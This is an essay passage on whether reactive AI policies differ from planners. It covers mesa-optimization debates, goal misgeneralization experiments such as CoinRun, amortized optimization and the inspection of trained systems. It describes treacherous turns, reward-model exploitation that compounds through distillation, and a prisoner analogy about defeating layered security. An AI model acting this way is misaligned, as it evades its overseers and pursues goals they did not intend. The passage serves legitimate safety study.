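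Dreamer and AlphaZero thus inherit something that the goose doesn't. Their training used a model of what would follow to compare, or at least score, courses of action that nobody had taken. The real consequences of variants that already existed shaped the goose's pull. She inherits the results of optimization, if evolution counts as optimization, but evolution made no plan for her to inherit.

Animals can plan during their lives, but evolution mostly doesn't preserve the results. Pope explains why in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. In species other than humans, what each generation learns is lost when it dies, and only changes to the genome pass to the next. Humans keep part of their knowledge through culture. Unlike evolution, AlphaZero's training puts the results of each search directly into the network that will play the next game.

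Planning can also shape an instinct indirectly, through what biologists call the Baldwin effect. Suppose that some birds work out how to crack a new kind of nut. Birds born with a tendency to strike it in the right place will then learn faster and may leave more young. Over many generations, the strike could become instinctive. The ancestors' planning would have influenced the instinct by making certain variants useful, although selection has no foresight and no plan was ever copied into the genes.

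### Whether foresight in the past should count

If we classify a system by what it computes now, its history makes no difference. A cart that got the rule −x/2 from the workshop does the same arithmetic as one that got it from the programmer's algebra. Neither is a planner or an optimizer, however much planning went into producing the rule.

The difference matters more to people who want to say that a reactive policy's planning happened earlier. They can point to the searches run in training for AlphaZero's policy head, but for the goose, nobody can find an event in which anything predicted that a lost egg would mean fewer goslings. Calling the retrieval "planned" would add nothing to saying that it was useful to her ancestors. A defender of the creation-process criterion can accept this, since the criterion covers goal-directedness in general and doesn't imply that every goal-directed process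 plans.

Domestic animals suggest that foresight used in making something should be credited to the maker, not the product. Natural selection produced the wolf's stalking. The sheepdog's crouch and stare developed from that stalking with help from breeders, who chose which dogs to mate based on the puppies they expected. The sheepdog's instinct therefore owes more to planning than the wolf's does, but few people would conclude that the sheepdog is more of a planner when it stares at a sheep. Block would have credited the foresight to the breeders, as he credited his machine's intelligence to its programmers.

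Knowing whether a behavior came from planning still helps predict where it will fail. A planner can prepare for situations that have never arisen, as the makers of a chess tablebase do when they solve positions nobody has played. Selection can prepare a species only for conditions like those its ancestors met, so turtle hatchlings on a lit beach may crawl toward the lights instead of the sea. On the other hand, a policy trained inside a model can learn to exploit the model's mistakes. Selection can't cause this failure, because every variant has to survive in the real world.

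### Instinct mixed with adjustment

Real animals are rarely a pure case of either kind. Lorenz treated the goose's behavior as a combination, since she steers the egg while the pull runs to completion. But he insisted that each component was either wholly instinctive or wholly based on experience. According to Brigandt (2004), in *The Instinct Concept of the Early Konrad Lorenz*, he denied that there were transitions between the two, whether during an animal's development or in evolution, a view that contradicted every earlier account of instinct.

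Tinbergen's 1951 book *The Study of Instinct* described instinct as a built-in system of motivation that worked somewhat like a hydraulic machine. Critics objected to the assumption that behavior is innate and to the lack of a plausible physiological basis. *Niko Tinbergen and questions of instinct* (Beer, 2020) reports that Tinbergen largely accepted these criticisms. In later accounts of the mammalian brain, the hypothalamus contains separate circuits for hard-wired behavior aimed at needs such as feeding, drinking and mating, while other circuits learn more general and flexible goals that serve the same needs.

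Wasp behavior is mixed in the same way. In the 1950s, Walter Teschner watched a wasp bring a caterpillar to her nest on a steep slope, where it slid away each time she turned around to grab it. After six failures, she seized it by the middle instead of the front, dragged it to a spot above the opening, and braked it with her legs while she turned. Teschner regarded this as a new strategy, but an observer can't tell whether she foresaw that the new grip would help or varied her movements until one worked.

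The wasps that G. P. Baerends studied in the 1930s kept several nests at once and brought caterpillars to each over a period of days. A wasp began the day by visiting a nest without bringing prey. Baerends replaced the nests with plaster ones that he could open, and showed that when he changed a nest's contents before this visit, the wasp changed how much food she brought later, sometimes even the next day. The amount depended on what she found, including how many caterpillars remained and how far the larva had grown.

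This wasp is far from the mindless one in the story, but her behavior doesn't show that she plans. A stored rule that takes the number of caterpillars and the size of the larva as inputs would produce the same deliveries. To show that she compares possible deliveries, an experimenter would have to test whether she responds sensibly to a change her ancestors never met, or look inside her brain.

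## Whether the safety argument needs search at run time

Whether a trained AI system searches while it runs matters for safety because the best-known argument about learned goals begins with a system that searches. The inner alignment problem, as Hubinger and colleagues define it, is to make a mesa-objective match the base objective. The outer alignment problem is to make the base objective match what the programmers want. A policy can have an inner alignment problem only if it has a mesa-objective, and a reactive policy may not have one. The cart's stored rule, for example, contains no objective.

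Hubinger and colleagues write that developers might not need to solve inner alignment if they could prevent mesa-optimizers from arising. A company might then plan as much as it liked during training and deploy only a policy that reacts. The safety of this approach depends on an assumption in one of their footnotes. Their underlying worry is a system that pushes the world toward a coherent but unsafe objective, and they assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, though they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. If it isn't necessary, a policy without search could still competently pursue the wrong goal.

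### Is the definition too narrow?

Barnett (2019), in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, objected that the definition of a mesa-optimizer seems to exclude humans, supposedly the standard example. He suggested that people making a decision usually consider at most three or four alternatives, so the decision depends mostly on the heuristics that propose them. He also saw little reason to think that people compare the alternatives against an explicit objective. If humans are dangerous without being mesa-optimizers, an AI system could also be dangerous without being one.

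Barnett also described a small network that plays a maze game, where it gets a reward for each chest it opens and each chest uses up a key. Going to the nearest key is a good way to earn reward, and a network could do this by following the walls until a key comes into view. It would seem to be pursuing keys, but it would not compare plans. He preferred to talk about "malign generalization", in which a system trained for one thing does another, with results that people would consider worse than complete failure.

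Wei Dai asked for a realistic example without mesa-optimization, and pointed out that people who carry out a terrorist attack must have searched for a plan. He also suggested that deliberate choices keep training the brain's heuristics, so those choices may matter most even if heuristics directly produce most behavior. Barnett accepted that he hadn't argued his case adequately.

Another commenter compared three prisoners. Alice thinks about escape in every free moment. Carol never does, though she would walk out through an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and works on escaping for one. If the prison has five layers of security that each work 90 percent of the time, all five will fail together by chance only once in 100,000 times, so Carol will almost certainly stay inside. Alice and Bob will look for a way to make all five fail at once. The commenter concluded that what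 matters is whether explicit optimization for a misaligned goal explains any substantial part of a system's behavior. Humans meet this standard, and so might reasoning models, which answer some questions directly and try out alternatives in writing for others.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the argument for risk doesn't depend on the definition. Whether or not a system searches, its capabilities might carry over to new situations while its objective does not. He identified the objective using Dennett's intentional stance, which ascribes goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behavior. Hubinger later named this approach on AXRP as an alternative to his own definition. But Shah thought that remedies do depend on the definition. People who accept the strict definition might try to find the mesa-objective in a network's parameters and check it, which wouldn't work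 for a dangerous system with no explicit objective.

Shah wanted researchers to worry about any system that generalizes badly in a goal-directed way. He thought that most readers of Hubinger and colleagues worried only about systems that fit a strict definition, with an explicit search, world model and objective, and he considered it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would fit it. Reasoning models have since weakened that prediction. One of Hubinger's co-authors was happy to drop the claim that agents are optimizers, but wanted to keep the claim that a system's own goals generally differ from the reward used to select it.

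Barnett gave a more detailed example in *Malign generalization without internal search* (2020). Suppose a lunar lander trains only on red landing pads and learns rules for firing its thrusters depending on whether red ground is to its left, to its right or directly below. If it later encounters a blue pad and a red crater, it will fly competently to the crater. Barnett thought an agent with this basic structure could become very capable if its rules called on subroutines for tasks such as proving theorems or finding the fastest route to Paris.

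Hubinger saw the more capable version as an optimizer whose objective changes with the situation, and expected researchers to be able to read such simple rules fairly easily. He was more concerned about systems whose objective and optimization keep altering each other, as they seem to in humans. He also thought, though he was uncertain, that a system needs optimization to have capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk. Barnett answered that one can describe even a calculator as maximizing something, and that an inspection method that assumes the system has an objective would fail on the lander. They agreed about what the simple lander would do, but not about whether anything built that way could do serious harm without relying on a search.

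### Selection and control

Abram Demski argued in *Selection vs Control* that the word "optimizer" covers two kinds of process. A selection process can try any candidate, evaluate it and try another, and only its final output matters. Gradient descent and a search through chess moves are both selection processes. A control process takes one path through the world, and each action affects what it can do next. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can't try several routes and then choose the best. Hubinger and colleagues count only selection processes as optimizers.

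In Demski's series of examples, a bottle cap has no sensors and does one job predictably. A thermostat responds to what it senses, and a plant is like a very complex thermostat, achieving complicated goals without representing them anywhere. A guided missile that tracks its target with a simple world model and steers by a formula has a model and an objective but is still not an optimizer in the strict sense. A chess program is a controller with a selection process inside, since it examines many moves before making one. Demski thought systems become agent-like somewhere before the chess program.

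This vocabulary suits training-time planning. Demski noted that a search often designs an effective controller, as when engineers use a physics simulation to train a network to control a robot. The selection happens in training and produces a controller. The cart's rule is such a controller, and so is Dreamer's actor, unless it learned to search. If Vendrov is right in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, most trained networks may be controllers too, because his argument counts against learned search but not learned control.

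Controllers would also fail differently. Demski thought that a powerful controller could be severely misaligned, but not through an explicitly worked-out treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it is in a position to do otherwise. Hubinger and colleagues have a related concern about mesa-optimizers that learn what training rewards and pursue it only as a means to their own goals. Demski warned that nobody understands mesa-optimizers well enough to be confident that controllers differ in this way. A policy can also behave well in training and badly elsewhere without planning to, as Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) showed in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* with language models deliberately built to fail this way.

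Demski later proposed the term "mesa-controller" for trained policies that steer effectively toward a misaligned objective, with or without search. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, asked which capable policies would not qualify. Ngo preferred to say "competent policy" and add, where it is true, that the policy contains search or learning. Demski then suggested that he meant competent policies that are not myopic, though he wasn't sure how to define myopia. A myopic question-answering system does not consider the consequences of its answers, so even a misaligned one isn't steering the world toward any outcome.

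The cart shows that a policy can avoid myopia without planning at run time. The rule −x/2 accounts for only the next step. The programmer could have stored a rule that accounts for every future step, but neither rule looks ahead when it runs. Dreamer's training adjusted its actor toward rewards far in the future, so the actor need not be myopic even if each action comes from one quick computation.

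The argument over terms has continued. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski claimed that the most useful definition of "mesa-optimizer" doesn't require explicit search. A commenter on his post *Formal inner alignment prospectus* wanted to reserve "inner alignment" for problems with an imperfect internal search, and to treat everything else as outer misalignment or an ordinary failure to generalize. This would change the name of the lunar lander's problem but not the lander's behavior.

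Even people who want a wider term don't seem to call a frozen reactive policy a planner on its own. Smith and Wellman did, but only as a label. Tom Everitt came closest when he extended Dennett's view of trees to a trained DQN, in a discussion of Hubinger and colleagues' work, and counted both as agents. But his claim was about agency, and he allowed that where the computation happens could matter for some skills that are hard to work out in advance.

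### Running past the coin

Two years after Barnett's post, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the kind of failure he had in mind. The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers put it in random places, the agents still competently reached the right end but generally ignored the coin.

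Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases where an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but appears to pursue a different reward from the one used in training. Their formal definition depends only on behavior. The agent must get little reward, and its path must be more likely to come from something pursuing a goal than from an arbitrary policy. In a small grid world, a policy that kept going to where the goal had been in training had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed by this measure. A policy that got stuck when its starting point moved had a probability of 0.07.

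Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization, and that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. They add that under a broad enough definition of mesa-optimization, goal misgeneralization might just be misaligned mesa-optimization. Their agents were feedforward networks, which have no loops, but they didn't test whether these networks had learned a short search. The CoinRun experiment therefore shows that researchers can find this failure without knowing whether a policy searches. It doesn't prove that a policy without search can fail this way, although the lunar lander example makes that easy to believe.

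In an implementation of Barnett's game of chests and keys, the training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen.

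The failures depended heavily on what the training levels had in common. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the agents' behavior. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, defined such failures without relying on Hubinger and colleagues' assumptions about internal structure. In their replication of the CoinRun result, placing coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere in testing.

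The failure can be hard to see in a crude score. In another replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 percent. An agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident, and the standard agent's small lead could come from avoiding monsters and lava better.

An inspector can also mistake an agent's goal by looking for it in the wrong component. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with a critic that estimated future reward. Its estimates were high at the end of a level whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall at the end passable, the critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the agents ran straight through it all 114 times. The critic had learned to assign high value to reaching the wall, while the actor had learned to go right. An inspector who treated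 the critic's values as the agent's goal would have been wrong, and might make the same mistake with DreamerV3, whose critic also takes no part in choosing actions.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured how consistent such learned goals are. They trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross in small mazes. Most of the agents trained on one object and then on another. They then put two objects in each maze, in combinations the agents had not trained on, and recorded which one each agent reached first.

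If an agent's choices are coherent, one score for each object should be enough to predict them. The chance of choosing A over B is then

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where a and b are the two scores. The test used 24 objects, which form 276 pairs, so 24 scores had to account for 276 results. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs. Training had not rewarded this consistency, since the agents had only ever had one goal at a time.

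The agents' first goals also persisted after training on a second one, and reversing the order of training could change their final preferences. Shape usually mattered more than color, but one of Langosco and colleagues' agents favored color. After training to reach a yellow line, it chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. Brown and Young's results show that ordinary training can produce fairly coherent goals without anyone designing a search. But Brown and Young didn't test whether the networks search, so Hubinger and colleagues' question of whether search is necessary is still open.

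*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that no known example of goal misgeneralization comes close to what a catastrophe would require, and that many depend on very simple systems. Any current language model could explain why it is a mistake to collect keys and ignore chests. This is a good reason not to treat CoinRun as evidence of a coming catastrophe. It is less reassuring about more capable systems, because a network doesn't always act on its best evaluation. Leela's policy head, for example, sometimes chose a move that the network's own value head rated below the correct one.

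### Are amortized agents safer?

Even if a reactive policy can pursue the wrong goal, it might be less dangerous than a planner. Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* argues that a direct optimizer, which works out a solution for each situation, can start to behave completely differently if it gets enough computing power. An amortized agent generalizes from its training data, and current networks can't do this accurately far outside that data. More computing power would mostly help it model the data better. If the data contained little dangerous behavior, a better model should then be safer, and the main risk would be that it generalizes wrongly.

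Millidge gave the example of asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that explains how to align AI. The model's training data contains no such book, only people's guesses about what one might contain, so a model that predicted its data perfectly would produce a guess. He concluded that amortized agents are less likely to gain capabilities suddenly and are probably much safer overall. For such agents, dataset design matters as well as reward design. He expected advanced AI to be a mixture of the two kinds, mostly amortized, but was highly uncertain.

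Staying close to past behavior does not guarantee safety. The CoinRun agents kept doing what had earned reward in training, which was the wrong behavior once the coin moved. Commenters also doubted that anyone could predict how a policy will generalize to unfamiliar situations, since no one can list them all.

Some commenters objected that a trained network might contain a search, a possibility Millidge himself had allowed for. One argued that language models imitate goal-directed people so well that they probably do something close to a search in a single pass, and another replied that learned heuristics could have the same effect. Another worry was that developers would build a search around an amortized model, as in best-of-N sampling.

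Another objection applies directly to policies trained by a planner. A commenter pointed out that developers can use extra computing power to generate more training data instead of fitting a fixed dataset more closely. If a planner generates the data, the data will include any unwanted solutions it finds, and the amortized agent will learn them. Removing them could be as hard as keeping the planner from finding them.

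Repeated distillation can make this much worse. Suppose that a reward model has a flaw, and one answer in 1,000 exploits the flaw and gets the highest possible score. Best-of-16 sampling returns such an answer about 1.6 percent of the time. A model trained to copy the results perfectly would give it equally often, without any search. If engineers apply best-of-16 to the new model and train again, and keep repeating this, the share of bad answers after k rounds is

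1 − 0.999^(16^k)

The model exploits the flaw 22.6 percent of the time after two rounds and 98.3 percent after three, even though each model stays as close to its training data as possible. In practice distillation is imperfect and developers may notice the problem, but an amortized policy is only as safe as the process that produced its data.

Direct and amortized optimization may still respond differently to a flawed reward. One commenter cited experiments that compared best-of-N sampling with reinforcement learning on the same reward model, and found that the harm from optimizing too hard followed a different mathematical pattern in each. Comparing the two methods on unfamiliar questions, where the reward model may be wrong, would also be useful.

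### What an inspector should check

If a policy contains no search, there may be no objective inside it to find. An inspector would learn more from the components that produced it: the cost function and model for the cart, the world model and reward predictor for Dreamer's actor, and the reward model for a language model trained on best-of-N answers. For Dreamer, the inspector could compare imagined trajectories with real ones and look for predicted rewards that the real environment doesn't give. Developers would therefore have to keep these components after training, even though the deployed policy doesn't use them.

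Checking the training components isn't enough, because a policy can make mistakes that the search used in training doesn't, as Leela's network did on puzzles. An inspector should test the policy itself, especially in situations that separate the intended goal from anything that coincided with it in training. Tests that moved the coin and opened up the wall showed that the agents were pursuing neither.

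If the policy does contain a search, the search's objective matters too, and finding it might reveal a bad goal before the system acts on it. Engineers might also be able to replace the objective and leave the rest of the search alone, as they could with PlaNet but probably not with the Sokoban network. Replacing it may achieve less than they expect, though, because the part that proposes plans can matter more than the part that chooses among them.

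Knowing the system's objective would not be enough to predict what it does, either. Everitt described an agent that uses tree search and a learned model to maximize reward. In unfamiliar situations the model may be wrong, and the agent may then do things that have little to do with reward. One of Hubinger's co-authors replied that if we know how a system uses its objective, we at least know where to expect failures, such as places where the model stops being accurate. The inspector would need to check the model inside the policy as well as the one used in training.

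An inspector usually won't know whether a network searches, and failing to find a search doesn't prove there isn't one. The checks on training are worth doing either way, since training also produced any search the network contains. Looking for an internal objective is an additional check, most worthwhile for systems that already show signs of searching, like the Sokoban agents and reasoning models, and for any system capable enough that a planned deception would be hard to catch by testing its behavior.
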